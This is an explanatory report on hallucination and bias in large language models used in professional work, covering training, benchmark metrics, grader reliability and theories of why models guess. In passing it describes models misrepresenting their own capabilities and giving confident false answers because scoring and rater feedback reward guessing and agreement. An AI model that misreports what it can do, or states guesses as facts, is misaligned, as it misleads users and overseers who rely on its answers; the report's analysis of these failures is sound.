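# Hallucination and Bias in Large Language Models and Their Effect on Professional Use

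## What hallucination and bias are, and why they matter at work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Lawyers, doctors, recruiters and surveyors use these models to draft letters, summarise files, look things up and sort applications. Hallucination and bias limit how far they can rely on the results. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people that depends on their group rather than their relevant qualities.

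Before each new use of a model, somebody has to decide whether it may do that piece of professional work and how much checking is needed. Hallucination and bias both affect this decision, which depends at least as much on the task as on the model. A wrong date in an internal note takes a few minutes to fix, but in a notice to end a lease it can cause the client to lose the right to leave.

### How a language model is made

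Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples of text through the model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. After weeks or months, the developers have a base model, trained only to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the goal as density estimation: the model approximates the probability distribution of the text it learned from. A false sentence can resemble that text as closely as a true one, so it can do equally well by this measure.

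Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, further training on a chosen set of examples such as a firm's own documents. It also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

Human ratings are a weak substitute for fact-checking. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model outputs and another to score the same outputs for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotations.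 The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, and quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, though the direction of cause is unclear). The study used crowdworkers and 2023 models, and expert raters might do better. Still, training on such ratings could plausibly make a model's prose more confident without making it more accurate. Raters also prefer responses that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this tendency among the accepted explanations of hallucination.

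Mathematics and programming are a partial exception, because developers can automatically reward a model for answers that a program has verified. No comparable checker exists for most office work, such as a summary of a witness interview or an opinion on a damp wall. Even where training included a check, it applied only to the training examples. Next-word prediction does not test a new sentence before the user reads it.

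A firm usually buys a larger system built around a model, with filters, web access and connections to other software. Many such systems use retrieval, which means they fetch documents and give them to the model so that it bases its answer on them rather than on its training. Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model still writes the answer by the same process of prediction.

### Hallucination

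The word "hallucination" is a metaphor, and Kalai and colleagues note that the failure differs fundamentally from a human perceptual experience. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model of 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong. Each date was a plausible answer, as hallucinations typically are.

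There are two kinds of hallucination. A factual error is a false statement about the world. For example, an accountant asks for the filing deadline for a company's annual return, and the model gives a date a month too late. An unfaithful answer is a statement that the document supplied to the model does not support. For example, the accountant uploads a loan agreement, and the model's summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90.

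An answer can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of how well models summarise, gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is factually correct but misreports the passage. Similarly, if a summary of a witness statement corrects a wrong date without saying so, a lawyer relying on it will miss a discrepancy that might decide the case.

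Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, which mostly leaves out errors that are purely about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) widened the term to include those errors, because people had begun asking chatbots open questions without a source document. Other researchers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the schemes as overlapping and still unsettled. A buyer who reads that a model "rarely hallucinates" should ask which kind the vendor tested, since a test of how faithfully a model summarises contracts reveals little about how well it recalls the law.

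Hallucination is also hard to separate from ordinary bad reasoning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers count this as hallucination because the answer conflicts with what the question requires. Someone who checked only the facts in the reply, such as the short distance, would find nothing wrong.

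### Bias

Bias in this report means social bias, which *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. Statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction and need not involve social groups. For example, a valuation tool that prices every house 5% too low is statistically biased. When testing a model at work, it is more practical to leave the historical cause out of the definition of social bias, because an employer who must treat applicants equally has a problem whichever group the model favours.

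Bias takes two main forms, which researchers call allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm is unequal treatment in decisions about people, such as who gets the interview, the loan or the earlier appointment. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it as the inequitable distribution of "resources, opportunities, or services". The decision may depend on group membership directly or on a stand-in for it, such as a postcode. Representational harm is stereotyped or demeaning wording. Gallegos and colleagues illustrate it with a request for advice on starting work as a data engineer, where the model advises a man on identifying useful data sources but a woman on developing technical skills, as if she lacked them.

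The two forms of bias can occur separately. A model may write about everyone in the same courteous terms and still rank one group's applications lower. Early research often blurred this distinction. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of the field, compared the harms that papers cited as motivation with those their methods addressed. In one case, the motivation included unfair allocation of resources, but the technique addressed only questionable correlations between words. Similarly, a vendor's report that a model avoids stereotypes does not show that the model will treat job applicants fairly.

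*Characteristics of Harmful Text* also raises the concern that a model may work less well for some groups. Gallegos and colleagues cite a language-identification tool that failed to recognise African-American English phrases as English more often than it did their standard equivalents. In an office, a transcription or summary tool might make more mistakes with some clients' speech than with others'.

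Gallegos and colleagues also put the idea of equal treatment into symbols. Let M(G) be some measured outcome for group G, such as the share of applicants a model shortlists. Group fairness requires that for any two groups

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the user will tolerate. The formula leaves the hard choices open. M could be the shortlisting rate, or the rate at which the model wrongly rejects qualified people, and a model can pass on one and fail on the other. A stricter idea, which they call invariance, requires the model's output to stay the same when only the group named in the input changes.

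Tests of hallucination and bias rely on a few more terms. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know" | The model replies that it cannot find the clause |
| Hallucination rate | The share of cases that a test counts as hallucinated; it needs an "of what" | 5% of summaries is a different result from 5% of sentences |
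| Wrong-answer share | Wrong answers divided by all questions asked, including those the model declined to answer | 50 right, 20 wrong, 30 declined: 20% |
| Calibration | Agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right | Answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
| Paired audit | A test that gives a model two files identical except for a sign of group membership and compares its decisions | Two CVs that differ only in the first name |
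| Selection ratio | One group's selection rate divided by another's; 1 means equal treatment | 30% of women and 40% of men shortlisted: 0.75 |

### What sets professional use apart

In professional work a named person answers for the output, so a surveyor who signs a valuation cannot blame the software for errors in it. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for surveyors, has written this responsibility into *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), a standard that took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies worldwide. In its commentary, RICS argues that the gains from AI depend on a surveyor's judgement in framing the work and taking responsibility for the result, and that the "AI system cannot supply that itself." *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in real estate valuation* (Sellars, 2026) lists hallucinations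 and bias among the reasons for the standard, along with weaker human oversight and gaps in liability.

Errors often hurt people who did not choose to use the model. A patient, a job applicant or the other side in a lawsuit may never learn that a model was involved, and so have no chance to check its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the documented harms. Its examples include fabricated court citations and a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers.

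Plausible errors are also hard to notice. Any reader would stop at a sentence of gibberish in a contract, but could miss a wrong notice period in a well-written paragraph. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls language models "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines". Hu and colleagues add that detection is hardest when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise in the subject. Lack of expertise is a particular problem in professional use because people tend to ask for help with what they know least well.

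Human review of the output helps less than one might hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. Labelling differs from giving professional advice, and the report notes that over-reliance varies with the task and with how accountable people are. A solicitor who could lose their licence may well read more carefully. But this adds to the checking cost, the time and money spent finding and correcting a model's errors before anyone uses its output, which can use up the hours the model saved.

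A reviewer can check a doubtful citation against the law report, but has nothing to compare with a single rejected application that comes with sensible reasons. Bias appears only as a pattern across many files or in a paired audit, so a firm that checks every output for accuracy may still miss it entirely.

### Early evidence

Researchers had found stereotypes in language software well before chatbots. Much of the early work concerned word embeddings, in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the contexts where the word appears. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) cites 2017 work by Caliskan and colleagues on biased associations in embeddings, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender. The associations came from the text; nobody had programmed them in. Researchers at the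 time warned that a search engine built on such embeddings would tend to rank male computer scientists above female ones.

The most influential early result on false statements came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects including health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

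Larger models did better on most tasks, but surprisingly, the largest were generally the least truthful on Lin and colleagues' questions. In one family, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than a far smaller one. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, because people repeat them so often that a model that predicts human text well will repeat them too. To rule out the style of the questions as the cause, they changed one to three words in each to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions.

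Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as truthful, and small models gave more empty or irrelevant answers. Between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, the share of true answers fell from 37% to 20%, but the share both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. So part of the decline came from larger models giving definite, false answers where smaller ones had said nothing useful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow empty answers, so this doesn't explain the whole decline. The change was still unwelcome for professional users, who may put a definite false answer in a file but would only lose time on an empty one.

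Lin and colleagues noted that an offensive statement, like a popular myth, can be more probable in the training text than a better alternative, in which case a model that imitates the text more closely is more likely to repeat it. They expected fine-tuning to help more than size alone, and results they added later gave some support to this. Newer models, several of them with extra training or better-filtered data, improved again at the largest sizes, but so slowly that a straight-line projection put even an absurdly large model at about half the human score. The researchers put little weight on that projection because it used only three data points per model, and it remained an open question whether scale would eventually stop models from repeating either myths or prejudice.

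## How to read a published hallucination rate

In Lin and colleagues' results, the largest GPT-3 model looked either worse or slightly better than the smallest, depending on how the researchers treated empty answers. Published hallucination rates vary much more, for similar reasons. In October and November 2025, testers published rates from 0.6% to 81% for well-known models. These rates can all be correct because the testers counted different things, divided by different totals and asked questions of very different difficulty.

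### Closed-book questions

A closed-book test asks a model factual questions without giving it documents, web search or other tools, so it measures what the model can recall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, runs a prominent one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The intent was to test facts that only an expert would know. The testers tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer.

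A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the answer counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers, the three main results are:

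accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so it describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the chance that any given answer is wrong, though readers can easily mistake it for that.

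Those two numbers can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting, the current leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (revised October 2026), answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share it answered wrongly. It declined the remaining 9% or got them partly right. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, which is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%, although only about one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong.

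The table gives the same quantities for two older models on the original version and for two hypothetical models. Some figures are calculated from published ones, so they are approximate. When Artificial Analysis made v1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the Fable row is not comparable with the two below it.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
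|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| GPT-5 (high), original version | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original version | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Imaginary: knows 95%, guesses the rest wrongly | 95% | 5% | 100% | 90 |
| Imaginary: declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the test's launch, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that answered nearly every question correctly and never declined to answer would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

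Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on v1.1, one of the two lowest. Its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64. Given its 4% rate, that means its accuracy is about 65% or less. It answered at most 4% of questions wrongly, against Fable's 12%, but its share of right answers was also at least 14 percentage points lower.

Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If Argon's accuracy were 65%, its ceiling, Argon would be better if a wrong answer did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one did good. If its accuracy were only 40%, that threshold would be about four times. A wrong filing deadline probably does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, while a wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session does almost no harm.

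LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate on v1.1, at 8%. A model of that size can store few expert facts, so it must have declined most of the questions. If it got 5% right, it would be wrong on 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, and most of its definite answers would be false. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the net score, since a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. They considered this rare in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, which limits what a model can gain by declining.

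### Summaries checked against a source

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard for a different task. Each model summarises a set of documents, and an automated detector checks every summary against its document. According to the definition quoted in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, the rate is the number of summaries that contain a hallucination divided by the total number the model generates. A summary with one unsupported statement therefore counts the same as a summary with five. This definition also excludes refusals, because they produce no summary.

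These rates are much lower because the model is given the correct information. In October 2025, the two best models hallucinated in 0.6% and 0.7% of summaries, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a rate of 4.8% on this leaderboard and 64% on the original AA-Omniscience. A buyer would judge Grok 4 very differently depending on which figure they saw.

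Vectara replaced its short test documents with longer and harder ones in late 2025, so older and newer scores are not comparable. CodingFleet lists 2026 scores ranging from 4.1% to 8.6% of summaries. A vendor who still advertises a rate below 1% may be citing a result from the old documents.

CodingFleet also found that the same model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 4.1% through one host and 4.9% through another. Hosts may add their own instructions or compress a model to save money, although a gap this small could also be chance.

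A low rate on this leaderboard is good evidence that a model will add few unsupported statements when it condenses a document such as a lease or a set of minutes. It doesn't show that the summary will include what matters, because a model that copied three unimportant sentences word for word would make no unsupported statements.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

An answer such as an advice letter or research memo contains many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. Testers can check each claim separately, then report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers with at least one error. The second figure is usually much higher.

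OpenAI reported error rates per claim and per response for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025. According to AIgazine, about 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the responses.

Length explains most of the gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with seven claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and a memo with 50 claims has about a 33% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several sentences, so the true figure for the memo may be lower. Even so, a rate per claim understates the chance that a long document contains an error. A model can also lower its rate per claim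 by padding an answer with obviously true claims.

### Tests built from earlier models' mistakes

Laboratories also test new models on prompts that earlier models answered incorrectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a set of anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The card's text doesn't give the number of conversations or identify the grader. OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are unusually difficult.

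Some tests take their prompts from the failures of one developer's models, so they are a poor basis for comparing developers, though they are useful for checking whether that developer has fixed known problems.

Tests built from a model's past failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question wrongly half the time, and testers keep only the cases where it failed. If they run the same model again, it will fail on about half of those cases, so its errors will appear to have halved even though the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one corrects for this. A smaller bias remains, because the prompts still concentrate on the old model's weaknesses and not on any new ones in its successor. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations of this kind, which is encouraging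 but does not show how often Astra errs on a typical request.

### A figure that changed twice in a day

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on another test, which the company calls its internal hallucination benchmark. The announcement does not define the benchmark. The figures appear in a table about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Nearby, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. The benchmark may well count false claims such as "I can send that email for you", and if so, it is not much use to a lawyer worried about invented cases.

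The figures were also unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September 2026. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 pm, while Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes increased Astra's advantage over Sol from about threefold to nearly fivefold. By the following evening, both rates had returned to their original values.

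OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what they had changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, complaining that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

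A hallucination rate is less precise when it is measured on fewer items. If a model hallucinated on 4 of 100 items, its true rate on similar items could plausibly be about 2% to 10%. With 42 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 3% to 6%. Without knowing how many items were tested, a reader can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance. If results vary by a few points from run to run, a one-point difference between two vendors isn't a good reason to choose one over the other.

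The announcement also states that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting, so a firm that chooses a faster or cheaper setting may get worse results.

### How reliable the graders are

People can't grade thousands of answers from dozens of models each month, so most published rates depend on a model that grades other models' answers. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidate graders with human grading and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades agreed most closely with the human ones. This method works well for short factual answers, because the grader is given the correct answer and only needs to compare the two.

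Changing the grader seems to make little difference to Artificial Analysis' overall results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its automated checks to a newer model in an August update, most tested models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. This is some evidence that the rankings are reliable, but weaker evidence that any single hallucination rate is, because the index averages many tests. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

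Checking a summary is harder than checking a date, because the grader must decide whether a paraphrase goes beyond its source. *FaithBench* deliberately used difficult cases, summaries on which popular automated detectors had disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Detectors do better on ordinary summaries.

Small grading errors can greatly distort a low hallucination rate. If 2% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the grader catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 3% of the good summaries, the published rate would be about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. About two thirds of the flagged summaries would be fine. With the same grader, a true rate of 60% would be published as about 49%, a much smaller proportional error. Before relying on a difference between 1% and 2%, a buyer should look for evidence that people have checked a sample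 of the grader's decisions.

### Right on average and right every time

Most of these rates are averages, often from a single attempt at each question. Such averages can be very stable. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores hardly changed. But a model can score the same each time while getting different questions wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent models are on tasks that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising.

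The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each model found a right answer in every family when only one success in four was required, so the lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

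Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect model, because the chance of getting every task right falls as the number of tasks grows. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four tasks in a row right about 89% of the time and 20 in a row about 54% of the time. This matters most when nobody checks each result, for example when a property manager has a model read the break date from every lease in a portfolio.

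The absolute figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary office work. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that works only with text might see fewer failures. But a firm can easily copy the method by running the same 50 files through a model several times, with small changes in wording, and counting how many it gets right every time.

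### Questions to ask of a published rate

- What counted as a hallucination: an error about the world, a statement missing from the source, or a false claim about the model's own abilities?
- What did the testers divide by? The numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers are more useful than any single percentage.
- How many items did the test have, and did the testers choose them because an earlier model had failed on them?
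- Did the model have the same documents and search tools that it will have at work?
- Which version of the test does the figure come from, and which model, effort setting and host?
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often did people agree with the grades?
- Did the model have to be right once or every time?
- For long answers, is the rate per claim or per document, and how long were the documents?

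## Which questions a model is likely to get wrong, and why

An average error rate combines questions a model almost never gets wrong with questions it has little chance of getting right. Language models seldom misstate the capital of a country, but a model that has never read a person's date of birth can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, gave the fullest account of this difference in a 2025 paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that next-word prediction leads a base model to guess at facts that follow no pattern, and that the usual tests then reward it for guessing.

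### From sorting statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task than writing. Suppose someone gives a model a list of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and asks it to sort them. A model that writes true statements about as often as they occur in real text has in effect solved this task already, because it gives true statements a higher probability than false ones. So a base model that sorts badly should also write falsehoods. The theorem that makes this exact uses the following symbols:

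- V is the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
- p(x) is the probability of text x in the source of the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that this source contains no errors.
- q(x) is the probability that the base model writes x. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.
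- The sorting test draws half its items from p and picks the other half evenly from E. A simple rule accepts x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of items that this rule sorts wrongly is s.
- T is the set of texts that the rule accepts. δ = |q(T) − p(T)| is the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the source.

For any base model,

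err ≥ 2s − |V|/|E| − δ

When the rule accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to s, which explains the factor of two. The rule can also reject true statements, because the model gives them too little probability. The missing probability goes either to texts that the rule accepts, which δ measures, or to false statements.

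For example, a single unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen the date gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It misclassifies the right answers, which make up half the test, so s is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

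The δ term is a weak measure of miscalibration. Calibration here means that the model writes the accepted texts about as often as they occur in the source, which is different from stating a sensible confidence when a user asks for one. Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If a model wrote the accepted texts too often, lowering all their probabilities together would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that change.

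The theorem has to allow for models that never make an error. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks several. For a model that always answers "I don't know", δ is close to 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. The terms also cancel for a model that only repeats sentences from its training data. If those sentences account for 80% of what the source produces, the rule wrongly rejects the other 20%, so 2s is 20%, but δ is also 20%. Both models avoid errors by predicting text poorly.

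The theorem implies that a model is likely to make errors where valid answers are hard to tell from invalid ones. Spelling is easy because it follows rules that a model can learn from examples. Counting letters also follows a rule, but most models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters harder to count. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Birthdays follow no rule, so neither a better design nor more reasoning will let a model work out a date it has never seen.

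### Facts that appear only once

The size of this last problem depends on how many such facts the training data leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates it using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed, and the later papers extend this approach to cover prompts and abstention. If many items in a sample appear only once, a larger sample would probably contain many new ones. The share of the sample made up of these once-seen items is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

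Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A calibrated base model writes about such people's birthdays at roughly that rate and gets nearly all of them wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The model may well be right about the birthdays that appear once, but their share of the data indicates how many others are missing from it.

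With r for the once-seen share, m for the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question and N for the number of training examples, the bound for arbitrary facts is

err ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. If r is 20% and δ is 0, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%. The rule of thumb therefore needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about r, so no general argument could raise the minimum much further.

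The once-seen share, r, is a share of mentions, not of people. If eight of ten birthday statements are about Einstein and the other two are each about a different local councillor, r is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate also applies only if questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A firm that uses the model only for background checks on local councillors should expect a much higher rate.

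Many workplace facts appear only once in a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why. They reason that if half of such posts state something found nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of those it writes. Kalai and colleagues suggest obituaries and the minutes of town meetings as other likely sources of once-seen facts. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

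The theory is less good at explaining errors in references to books and articles. Publishers, authors and libraries list the same work many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If this plausible explanation is right, models can get a type of fact wrong even when few facts of that type appear only once in the training data.

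### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated in exchange for fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. No model will answer every question correctly, because some have no available answer, but a model can decline to answer those.

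Making a model less calibrated does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, their lower bound on hallucination disappeared once the training data grew large enough, so more data might have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava removed this dependence on the amount of data. As long as a model keeps producing new statements about arbitrary facts, more data alone will not eliminate its errors.

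The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. The proof also leaves out prompts and counts any statement that can occur in the source as a fact. The result therefore doesn't show that every new sentence is suspect. For example, this limit doesn't apply when a lawyer asks a model for a new argument from known principles, though the argument may be bad for other reasons.

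### How tests reward guessing

If post-training can teach a model to decline, something else must explain why models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore can't lower the score and might raise it, even if the model is guessing a birthday and has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The researchers examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit but could still score a fair answer with factual errors above "I don't know".

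Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

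A penalty can make declining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, its average score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. The table gives the average score from answering at three levels of confidence. Declining always scores 0, so the model should decline wherever that average is negative.

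| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if 60% sure | Score if 80% sure | Score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual test) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) A firm can choose the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If a wrong break date in a lease does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

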